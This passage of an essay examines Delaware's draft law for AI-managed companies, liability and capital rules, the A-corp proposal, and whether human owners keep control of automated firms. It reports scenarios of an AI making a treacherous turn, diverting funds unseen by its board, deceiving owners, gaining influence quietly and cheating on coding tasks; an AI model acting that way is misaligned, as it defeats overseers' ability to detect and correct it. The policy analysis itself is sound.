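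The first presumption could cover a great deal. If an AIC run by the same model as Claudius signed an illegal onion contract, it would struggle to plead ignorance, because the training data very probably covered the Onion Futures Act. The second presumption applies a human standard, which may fit badly. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* lists things that agents might soon do and people cannot, such as delegating work to copies of themselves, talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. If an agent did one of these things, judges would have to decide what a prudent individual would have foreseen, even though no individual could have done the same.

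The draft presumes knowledge for both the AI and the company, but intent only for the AI. Since the AI manager is the company's agent, a court might well treat the AI's intent as the company's, so a supplier deceived by the AI on its own initiative would probably have a good case against the company. Neither presumption covers the owner, so to hold the owner liable, the supplier still has to show what the owner knew or did.

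### Entry and expiry

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. Four of them would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission. The governor and the Secretary of State would appoint the other six. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application. An applicant would have to describe the risks to outsiders, submit a plan for closing the test down and swear that it can switch the AI agent off.

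Applicants can also ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages still apply. The chair of the subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that he did not know which exemptions companies would want and would find out when they applied.

The state official in charge can suspend an AIC immediately, or order its dissolution, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its owner is breaking the law or departing from the approved plan. Otherwise, each test can last up to 24 months. The whole trial ends 30 months after it starts, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. Patibanda-Sanchez wants to make the AIC a permanent part of the law if the trial goes well.

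### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Minimum capital matters because a company that cannot pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a firm with $1 million in capital can earn an extra $0.2 million by running its plant in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $0.5 million (1% of $50 million), which is more than the firm gains, so it would be better if the firm refused.

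The firm, however, cannot lose more than the $1 million it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $10,000. Taking the risk leaves it $190,000 better off on average. A well-informed manager who gets the sums right and cares only about the firm's money will take the risk every time, even without malice.

In general, such a firm takes a risk if the gain is larger than p × min(K, H), where p is the chance of the accident, K is the firm's capital, H is the harm, and min means the smaller of the two. More capital changes the answer:

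| Firm's capital | Firm's expected loss | Average result for the firm after the $0.2 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.01 million | $0.19 million better off |
| $10 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million better off |
| $20 million | $0.2 million | Breaks even |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million worse off |

With $20 million in capital, the firm has nothing to gain from taking the risk, and with any more it will refuse. If the accident happened anyway, the victims would still be $30 million short, so deterring the firm takes much less capital than compensating everyone.

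A firm needs far more capital when the possible disaster is rarer and larger. If the risk were a 0.1% chance of $500 million in harm, society's expected loss would be the same $0.5 million, but the firm would need $200 million before it broke even. A single minimum for all AICs would therefore be far too low for some businesses or too high for others. The draft also requires each AIC to have enough capital for its particular business, which could solve the problem if officials enforced it strictly. The Secretary of State, who would set the minimum, has welcomed the fees that new AICs would bring in, so she has a reason not to set it very high.

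The other remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that set its premium equal to the expected harm would charge $0.5 million for full cover, and the firm would not pay that to earn $0.2 million. If insurance were voluntary, the firm would have no reason to buy more than $1 million of cover, because it has only $1 million to lose. That cover would cost about $0.01 million.

The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy insurance for its owner's liability but doesn't require it to. Such a requirement might be hard to meet, because insurers are wary of AI. *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?*, an article in the French trade magazine RSE Magazine, counts 2,369 filings in force across 49 US states in mid-2026 that exclude generative AI from insurance cover. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, says the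 AIC is arguably an entirely new challenge for that industry. An insurer with no record of past accidents can only guess at the 1% in the example, and the remedy works only if the guess is roughly right.

### When the owner has to pay

Suppose the firm in the example is an AIC and the accident happens. The victims take the firm's $1 million and are still owed $49 million. The draft gives the member limited liability, so the member does not normally owe the rest.

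Victims can get past this shield if the member used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of law, which here includes even conduct that the member should have known was illegal. They can also get past it if the member let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. This second exception gives owners a reason to write a broad statement.

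Too little capital also weakens the member's liability shield, though less than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary suggests. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, nobody can hold the member liable just by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. If it had too little, victims can make that argument but must still prove it.

A less obvious clause, which requires the member to add capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, could matter more. A creditor can enforce this duty. Delaware's LLC law already gives creditors a similar right, but it depends on what the member has promised. In a case described in a Delaware court opinion, a man who had lent money to a company sued its co-founder for never making the contribution that was meant to repay him.

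The AIC draft sets no explicit limit on this duty. Once the company owes $50 million, it isn't adequately capitalised, so the duty, read literally, would require the owner to supply the missing money. That would largely abolish limited liability for AICs, which cannot be what the drafters wanted. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that limited liability was the incentive for companies to take part. Another clause protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile it with the capital duty. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, who writes on a business law blog, also questions whether the form would protect owners as intended.

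Even the literal reading helps only if the owner has enough money. An owner with $50 million or more would expect to lose about $500,000 from the risk and would stop the AI from taking it. If the owner is an LLC with $2 million, the two companies together have $3 million to lose, and their expected loss is only $30,000. The draft guards against this by requiring applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalised. Demanding a guarantee from whoever is at the top of the ownership chain would be safer, and Fasken raises a parent company guarantee as a possible addition.

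### A defendant with assets, or a shield for investors

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and that a company form makes an agent "legible to law". A victim would then have a named defendant with a bank account and a record of what it did. If no US state offers such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for Delaware to ignore the idea.

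The strongest argument for the trial is the information it would provide. It would require each company to log its software's decisions, hold a minimum amount of cash and warn its suppliers that an AI runs it, none of which an ordinary LLC has to do. Regulators would also learn something about how such companies fail.

The argument about the missing defendant is weaker, because an ordinary company that uses an AI agent to buy and sell can already be sued. A state could also require the company to keep logs without offering its owners anything in return. WHYY also quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who said the AIC looked like "a solution in search of a problem". Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

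The AIC may also do little about anonymous offshore firms, because an operator who wants to escape the courts will not volunteer for a pilot program with logs and inspections. The program is more likely to attract firms that would have stayed in the United States anyway.

Critics of the AIC share LoPucki's worry about losing the people who fear prison and disgrace, and Fasken adds that managers also have a conscience and jobs to lose. Suppose that in the example a human manager would get a $10,000 bonus for taking the risk, but would face prison and disgrace if the accident happened. At a 1% chance of an accident, she should refuse if she would give up more than $1 million to avoid that outcome, as most people presumably would. Her refusal protects the public even though the firm has only $1 million and its shareholders would like her to go ahead.

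An AI manager under the Delaware draft receives no bonus and cannot be sent to prison. Its developers may have trained it to refuse dangerous work, which could be a better safeguard than fear of punishment, but the draft does not require such training. A human owner can still go to prison for their own crimes, and so can the directors if the owner is a company. But an owner who leaves every decision to the AI may not know enough to be guilty of a crime.

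### The A-corp

If the owner doesn't fear penalties and the manager is software, the law could try to make the software respond to them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a company form for this purpose, the *Algorithmic Corporation* or *A-corp*, which identified humans own and AIs run.

They start from the problem that a court often cannot tell which AI did something. In their example, a homeowner in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced network service. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

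Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin identity* ties each AI action to a human who is responsible for it, similar to the way banks check who their customers are. *Thick identity* distinguishes the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable goals. A court needs only thin identity to fine the responsible human. To deter the AI itself, the court needs thick identity, because if it can't tell where one agent ends and the next begins, it will fine an AI that did nothing.

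The A-corp handles thin identity with a digital certificate, which the human owner gives to a high-level AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to order supplies but not to borrow money. An act counts legally as the company's only if it carries the certificate, so every such act can be traced to the owner. The Delaware draft requires a signed record of each action, but an action can be valid without one. The draft also lets the owner of an AIC change the AI's structure and training, so the AI manager that a court fines may no longer be the system that caused the harm.

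Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone assigning it. AIs need resources to achieve their goals, which they call the *resource constraint thesis*, and an A-corp would own the resources its AI uses. The AI that controls it therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might spend those resources on different ones. A-corps that choose badly would waste their assets and lose out to the rest. Over time, each A-corp should come to act like a single agent with consistent goals. That agent should avoid conduct that leads to fines, because fines take away resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues stress that the AI need not be conscious for this to happen, only competent at pursuing goals.

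### Would an AI respond to fines?

The article itself lists objections to this claim, beginning with anthropomorphisation, the mistake of treating software as if it were human. A fine can deter an AI only if the AI tracks its money and takes the risk of losing it into account when it plans. The evidence from the shops is discouraging, since Claudius was supposed to make a profit but at first lost money through careless pricing. It later did better, so the problem may go away as AIs become more competent. Until then, a fine on the company would mainly be a signal to its owner.

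A second objection is that an AI might make a *treacherous turn*, behaving well while humans can punish it and stopping once they can't. Fines don't change the AI's goals. They deter it only while it expects a court to find and seize the company's assets, so they deter it less if the company can move its money out of reach.

The judgment-proof problem also remains even if the resource constraint thesis is right. An AI manager that cares about its A-corp's resources and calculates well is in the same position as the firm with $1 million. It would accept a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm to gain $0.2 million, because it too can lose only $1 million. Making AI more responsive to incentives doesn't help much if the most it can lose is far less than the harm it can cause. An A-corp would need large capital reserves or compulsory insurance, just as an AIC would.

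This makes it harder to answer the remaining objection, about AI oligarchy and *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence step by step as AIs take over more of the economy. A-corps should be rich so that fines are effective, but people who fear disempowerment want to avoid rich companies under AI management. Human ownership is supposed to resolve this, since the wealth ultimately belongs to people, but it does so only if the owners can still overrule their managers.

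The certificate seems worth having even if fines have little effect on AIs, because it would make a responsible human much easier to find. But it would have to be mandatory. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient, and the operators with the most to hide would be the least likely to sign up.

### The Comer inquiry

None of this is law in Delaware yet. Officials announced the draft in June 2026. In late October, Griffith said the state's full AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

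On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the AIC could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also suspected regulatory capture, in which hidden interests could use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents since January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer replied publicly that the letter had come five days before an election and that he would wait for the politics to calm down.

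The suspicion has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the trial presented the plan with the founder of a firm building its framework. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. That sum is small, and Nay does not sit on the drafting subcommittee, but a leading role in the framework could be worth far more to his company.

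Comer may not get to finish the inquiry, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and of the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). A Democratic chair could drop the matter or pursue it. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) says the new majority has an opportunity to set limits on AI but is likely to face resistance from President Trump. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's legislature, shares part of Comer's concern and thinks the liability shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law could kill Delaware's incorporation business. Such a takeover would leave founders no friendlier state to move to.

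### Argentina

Argentina also has a bill. President Javier Milei has described companies that need no human shareholders, while the text reportedly requires a human administrator. Both can be true, because shareholders own a company and an administrator runs it. A company with a human administrator but no human shareholders would be the reverse of Delaware's AIC, which has an owner but no human manager.

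The administrator would give prosecutors someone to question and perhaps to jail. How much this deters wrongdoing depends on whether the administrator can refuse the software's proposals or only signs for a fee, as nominee directors do. If the company could not pay for an accident, there would be no human shareholder to ask for more capital.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects more broadly to giving AI this kind of legal standing. He warns that an incorporated AI could use a company's rights to lobby and donate to politicians, and so win further rights for AI. A human administrator would not prevent this, since they could lawfully approve the payments. Human shareholders could, but only if they noticed and had enough votes to replace the management.

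## Whether human owners keep control of automated firms

Argentina's companies might have no human shareholders, but most automated firms would presumably start with some. Alexander expected this to keep people at the end of every chain of ownership. He wrote in the Slate Star Codex post that introduced the battery company that humans "should always be the stockholders of last resort", but added "is this right?" in brackets.

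### Stockholders of last resort

His argument is historical and has four steps:

1. At the start there are people and no companies, so the first companies have to sell to people and raise money from them.
2. Later companies sell to those companies, or take investment from them.
3. Nobody pays to set up a company that serves no customer or investor.
4. Every chain of customers or shareholders therefore leads back to a human, however many companies lie in between.

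Knowing who first paid for a company doesn't settle who can claim its profits today, even if the start of the chain is hard to dispute. A widow who bought shares in the first company can leave them to a foundation, and the founder in Bayern's example can withdraw from an LLC after setting it up. Alexander also treats customers and shareholders together, although a company can lose one group without losing the other.

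His own test case is a closed loop of two companies that trade steel for mining robots, though each would also accept money. Alexander replies that nobody wants such a loop, so nobody would finance one except by accident. He cites two pricing algorithms that accidentally formed a loop and pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But those algorithms only had to change a number, whereas the steel and robot companies would have to keep replacing their machines.

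Suppose each robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. The two companies can grow by a fifth with every generation of robots. If each robot produces only 9 tonnes, they shrink unless someone outside supplies more steel. Real production also needs human labour, which they would have to buy from outside. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, argues that if labour were no longer a bottleneck, capital could keep growing by itself, more or less as self-replicating robot factories would.

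Human owners may still control a loop that works. If a retired couple owned both companies, they would notice that they never received a dividend, and they could order the steel maker to sell some steel for cash. The loop lasts only if the owners leave their money in it, cannot interfere, or don't exist. One way to remove human owners would be to have two LLCs own each other.

### Would anyone automate consumption?

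A common objection to the ascended economy is that firms automate work to save money, but nobody has a reason to automate consumption, which is the point of the work. On this view, an industry that produces only for itself is a bubble that will collapse. A reader called Graeme commented under the Slate Star Codex post that even if AI made almost everyone economically useless, a few million extremely rich people would still be there to buy things.

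The objection works well against the idea that someone would plan such an economy, but it is weaker if people drift into one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI replaces that labour, most people lose the income they spend, unless governments or their own investments provide another income. Trade between companies then becomes a larger part of the economy without anyone choosing this.

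Saving has a similar effect. An owner who reinvests every dollar is essentially ordering machines that make more machines. If most owners did this, people could own every share in the economy and still receive very little of what it produced. Bubbles often burst because investors ask for their money back, but some of these owners might never do so, and the reinvestment could continue.

### A hundred companies deep

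Alexander worried more about small errors. If a hundred companies separate a mine from the people it is meant to serve, and each company's aims differ slightly from its owner's, the mine could be run for purposes very different from what those people wanted. He mentioned a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that financial traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he wasn't sure whose needs it served.

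When each company in a chain owns the next, the total error depends on the direction of each company's error. If each company's goals point one degree away from its owner's, always in the same direction, the hundredth company is 100 degrees off, which is slightly against what the human wanted. If the errors go left or right at random, most of them cancel and the hundredth company is typically about 10 degrees off. Errors in the same direction are more likely if managers share a bias, such as preferring growth to dividends.

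Profits can also shrink as they pass through a chain of companies. If each company keeps 1% of what it should pass on, the human owner at the end of the chain gets 95% of the profits after five companies but only 37% after a hundred. If she can inspect the mine herself, she doesn't need to rely on reports from the companies in between, so long chains are mainly dangerous to owners who can no longer do this.

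Alexander himself gives the clearest exception to his argument. A rich philanthropist could set up an automated charity with a fixed instruction to support mathematical research. It might be a foundation, which has no shareholders, or a *purpose trust*, which holds money for a purpose instead of for particular people. Alexander expected such a charity to have little influence, because if it held 0.1% of the money, human preferences would still guide the other 99.9% of the economy. This reasoning assumes that the charity's share doesn't grow.

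### What owners can do with their shares

An owner may have a claim on the profits, the right to replace the manager, and enough understanding to know when to use that right. These three things can belong to different people. A pensioner whose savings are in an index fund has a claim on the battery company's profits, but the fund's managers usually vote on her behalf. It's quite possible that nobody involved knows how well the AI is running the plant. A trustee of the mathematics charity can replace its software but has no claim on its money.

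Even if Alexander's argument is correct, it shows only that human owners would keep their claim on profits. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, that ownership had already separated from control in large US corporations, because these companies had so many small shareholders that managers could run them with little interference. Shareholders have some remedies, since an auditor, a rival bidder or a large investor can usually learn the business well enough to challenge its managers.

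This remedy gets weaker if the manager is an AI that works much faster than its board. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the board meets once a month to review 100 of them, chosen at random. If one decision in a thousand diverts money from the owners, the AI will make about 300 such decisions between meetings, and the board will have about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. The board could have another AI read all the records, but it would then have to trust that AI, which might be a copy of the first and share its faults.

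The right to dismiss the manager also loses value if every available replacement would run the company the same way, or if no human could take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for humans to supervise closely, and expect firms that insist on close supervision to lose out to firms that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence on AI may be hard to reverse, because switching it off could become as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

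The blogger Beren concludes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people could lose practical control well before they lost most of their wealth, though he allows that owners usually keep some protection against the worst abuses. Shareholders can notice that their dividends have stopped without following 300,000 decisions a month, and they can have software tested or retrained in ways that no human chief executive would accept. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about their A-corp, whose owner would not want the company's money spent on the AI's own aims. Owners who noticed such spending would have good reason to intervene. But they might not notice an AI quietly gaining influence over suppliers while it grew the company and paid steady dividends.

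### The fund that never pays out

The mathematics charity could become much more important if it saved all its income. Suppose a fund with no owner starts with 0.1% of all wealth, so everyone else has 999 times as much. It earns the same return as they do but pays nothing out, so its wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs. With continuous growth, the fund would hold half of all wealth after ln(999) ÷ 0.02 years, or about 345 years. If the gap were 10 points, this would take about 69 years.

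| Gap in annual growth | Fund holds 1% after | 10% after | Half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 116 years | 235 years | 345 years |
| 5 points | 46 years | 94 years | 138 years |
| 10 points | 23 years | 47 years | 69 years |

The fund looks harmless for most of this time. With a gap of 2 points, it takes more than a century to reach 1% of all wealth, and by then no one who remembers its founding is alive.

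A gap of 10 points could come from ordinary behaviour if returns were high. If people spend a fifth of their investment income, their wealth grows 2 points a year more slowly than the fund when returns are 10%, and 10 points more slowly when returns are 50%. Trammell and Patel think returns in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%.

They expect wealth in such an economy to go to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. A family's commitment fails if one generation spends the fortune, and in an economy without wages the heirs could never earn it back. Software may stick to a saving policy more reliably. An unowned fund also has no heirs to get impatient, so it is the extreme case of the patient saver they describe.

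Some people might save just as much as the fund, which could slow it down a lot because it would never gain on them. The fund could also lose everything through bad investments, theft or war. If the chance of that is 0.5% each year, the fund has about a 71% chance of lasting 69 years but only about an 18% chance of lasting 345. The calculation also assumes that whoever controls resources today will control what those resources produce later. Christiano starts from the same assumption in *Machine intelligence and capital*, but calls it naive and "empirically untenable".

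### Taxes and payout rules

The most direct remedy is a tax on the fund's assets. If the gap is 2 points, a 2% annual tax removes it. The same tax on everybody's wealth would leave the gap unchanged if the recipients spent all the revenue, because the fund and everyone else's wealth would then grow more slowly by the same amount.

A tax on the fund's income works better when returns are high. In the example, everyone else spends a fifth of their income, so taking a fifth of the fund's income closes the gap whether investments earn 10% or 50%.

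Some taxes that work on rich people would collect little from the unowned fund. It would pay no consumption tax because it never consumes anything, and no inheritance tax because it has no owner who could die. Trammell and Patel treat a tax on consumption as roughly equivalent to one on capital income because, they argue, people eventually spend every dollar they invest, but this does not hold for the fund.

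US law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If a fund's wealth would otherwise grow 2 points faster than everyone else's, this is more than enough to close the gap, provided the money goes to people rather than to another such fund. If the gap is 10 points, the fund still grows 5 points faster after the payout and reaches half of all wealth in about 138 years. Trammell and Patel say that foundations can largely get around the requirement and that high returns would make it almost meaningless unless lawmakers raised it. A payout rule tied to returns, such as half of each year's income, would work better at high returns than a fixed percentage of assets.

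Family trusts generally have no such payout requirement. A legislature could instead make every trust end after a fixed period and hand its assets to living people. Most Western countries did something similar when they abolished the *fee tail*, which kept land in a family by preventing each heir from selling it. A limit of 100 years would stop the slow-growing fund at about 0.7% of all wealth. The fast-growing fund would hold about 96% by then, so the limit would have to be 20 years to have the same effect.

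Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his reply, *Dos Capital*, that it's unclear what would count as spending and that the rule would cause enormous waste. Both problems are smaller for a fund, since the rule could require the fund to give money to people.

### What keeps a title valid

These remedies work only if governments still enforce the law and the fund obeys it. Human owners also depend on the law being enforced and obeyed. Suppose the owner of the battery company wants to replace its AI manager. She files the change with the state and tells the bank to stop taking the old manager's instructions. If the plant does not comply, she asks a court to send bailiffs. People do or supervise most of this work today. If machines did all of it, her decision would take effect only if they followed the public register and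 the court, even when the old manager told them not to.

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, expects ownership to become more powerful after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour. He counts factories and data centres as capital, along with money. If machines can do every job, people can no longer rise by working or founding companies, so those who already own the machines keep their advantage. Scott Alexander, in his reply *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises the further argument that if everyone can use equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's money grows at about the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was.

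Trammell and Patel agree that ownership would matter more but expect wealth to become steadily more concentrated. As labour stops being a bottleneck, the share of income going to robot owners approaches 100%. They measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income, about 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If everyone lived off their investments, income would become about as unequal as wealth, or more so.

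This forecast mostly assumes that property rights will hold. Beren argues that humans could lose their dominant position even if nobody broke the law. He compares humans with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics. New kinds of capital, such as factories, made other people richer, and the aristocrats lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years. If human owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to AIs in each round of growth, that share halves after about 69 rounds. He thinks the real share of value that goes to established owners is probably below 50%.

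That last figure shows less than he suggests, because the newcomers who replaced the old owners were also people, so the wealth stayed in human hands. Wealth can pass to AIs only if they can keep it, and US law currently lets no AI own anything. In practice, though, an AI could keep wealth through a company that has no owner. Trammell and Patel assume instead that people will own the AI entrepreneurs as they own other capital, so the new fortunes will go to whoever owns the AI. Their disagreement with Beren therefore depends partly on whether governments allow companies without human owners, and on whether they can find those that exist.

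Mowshowitz argues that AIs would find it very difficult to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them. The first claim seems wrong, because an AI can trade on behalf of a company without owning anything itself. The AI Luna, for example, can already order candles with Andon Labs' money.

### Taking the property away

Other critics think the owners would lose everything. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that depend on force. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had the military advantage and took it. An AI far more powerful than any government would likewise have little reason to respect share ownership. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, compares claiming legal ownership of such an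 AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Machines might not need force to take control from human owners. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an AI much cleverer than people could persuade them to sign away their property in legally binding contracts. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines nobles who lose their wealth without a revolution because other nobles have filled the law with loopholes. *Keeping Capital Is the Challenge* adds that investments keep their value only if investors can still get reliable information. An AI manager could easily cheat an owner who relied on it for everything she knew about her company.

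Alexander replied to *On Owning Galaxies* in its comments. He agrees that nobody will own anything if AI escapes human control in a harmful way, but he thinks AI may well follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. Current specifications include instructions to serve users and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey only him would have to change the specification without his staff, shareholders or government stopping him, and could go to prison for trying. If nobody succeeded, the old economic order could continue because no one had time to replace it.

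Another commenter replied that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed the rules. That is a fair objection to relying on today's training methods, but Alexander was describing what happens if better methods work. A harder objection to answer is that a small committee in charge of the most powerful AI could push ordinary shareholders aside, as industrialists once did to aristocrats. He answered that such a committee would need support from existing business and political leaders, who would probably want to keep money and property. This might protect the largest shareholders in AI companies, but it is much less likely to protect a pensioner with a few shares in a battery plant.

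Another proposal is to let AIs own property, so that they have a stake in the legal system. If people and AIs held their assets through the same courts and registers, an attack on human titles might make the AIs' own titles less secure. Mowshowitz doubts that this would protect people for long. He points out that groups that lost power but kept their wealth have often later lost the wealth too, while everyone else's property rights survived.

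Property rights could also survive but stop mattering. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines benevolent AIs that gradually level out wealth, though he doubts that AI companies would build machines that follow their own moral judgement instead of instructions. He thinks voters would more likely tax the rich until their fortunes shrank, since the economy would no longer need them to work or invest well. Rich people might also divide their fortunes among thousands of children, although a single family that declined could keep wealth concentrated. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls permanent rule by rich owners a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone.

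Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume secure property while proposing heavy taxes on it, and he calls such taxes the nice way of not respecting property. But secure property and taxation depend on the same institutions. A government strong enough to make an AI manager hand over a plant to its human owner could also tax that owner.

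## Land, power, permits and competition between states

A government can put pressure on an automated battery plant without finding its owner, because the plant needs land, electricity, permits, machines and buyers, and officials have some say over each. Sceptics reply that this influence won't last, since a company can choose between governments and will avoid those that ask too much.

### What the plant needs

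A company holds its site because a land register lists it as owner or tenant and the courts will evict intruders. Officials can refuse to register a sale, zone the area for housing, or buy the land compulsorily. A company is more likely to run short of land that has a building permit and a power line than of empty land. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up.

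Mines are more exposed to permit refusals than factories are, because a company can't move an ore deposit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow an automated economy. But refusing a permit can also cut off supply. A battery maker can keep operating if the price of lithium triples, but it has to stop if it can't get any, at home or from abroad.

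The plant also depends on the grid operator to connect it. It could generate its own electricity, but gas turbines need fuel and usually an emissions permit, and solar panels need much more land.

Chips and machines often come from abroad, so either the exporting or the importing country can stop them. They also wear out, so a fully equipped plant will need its suppliers again. Governments can restrict software too. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A government can also ban the sale of the finished batteries or set a safety standard for them.

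### Ride-hailing without a company

The ride-hailing program in the Slate Star Codex post, which takes bitcoin and runs on other people's computers, seems to need very little land, power or permitting. No company runs it, so a government has no firm to dissolve, office to search or corporate bank account to freeze. If the police jail the programmer, copies of the program keep running. The government also can't take the program's bitcoin without the keys, or seize computers in a country that refuses to help.

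A city could still stop most of the rides without arresting every driver and passenger, because it only has to make driving for the program unprofitable. Suppose 10,000 drivers earn $150 a day each. The city hires 20 inspectors, who each book ten rides a day, and fines every driver they catch $10,000. Each driver then has about a 2% chance of meeting an inspector on a given day, so the expected daily loss is $200, which is more than the day's earnings.

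The program can't easily hide its drivers, because it has to show strangers where to find a car. Uber partly got around this in the 2010s with a tool called Greyball, which showed suspected officials cars that didn't exist. A more capable program might do this better. But drivers need ordinary money for fuel and rent, and the exchanges that convert their bitcoin usually have to check the drivers' identities.

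Self-driving cars would make the service easier to stop. Each car is worth more than most fines, carries a number plate and needs somewhere to charge. The program isn't a legal person, so it couldn't own the cars or sue to recover one that the police had impounded. An LLC could own them, but the government could then sue or dissolve the LLC.

Alexander's example works better for a purely online service, such as a program that sells translations for bitcoin. Even that program needs computers, and a capable AI manager needs far more computing power than software that matches drivers with passengers. Much of that computing power comes from data centres, which need large amounts of electricity.

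### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to join the state's main grid. His office announced that no project could move forward until the audit was complete (*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It also stopped giving approval for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on.

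Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes two sets of checks by ERCOT. The first tests whether Batch Zero applicants told the truth about their projects, and ERCOT can remove any that made materially false statements or don't reply in time. The second covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more that have not yet switched on, and ERCOT asks about their water use, public subsidies, cooling and ownership.

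The ownership questions would force unowned firms, such as two of Bayern's LLCs that owned each other, to disclose their structure or lie to the organisation that controls their electricity. However, Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that state regulators conceded in August that they had no explicit authority over such matters and would rely on voluntary statements from developers.

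Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions from the pause: data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, those that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Mondaq's legal commentary *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that developers in a hurry consider options that avoid the ERCOT process. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres, which presumably affected some projects that planned to burn gas on site.

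The permit halt ended in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT must file two reports by 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission, which oversees it, plans to discuss them on 17 December.

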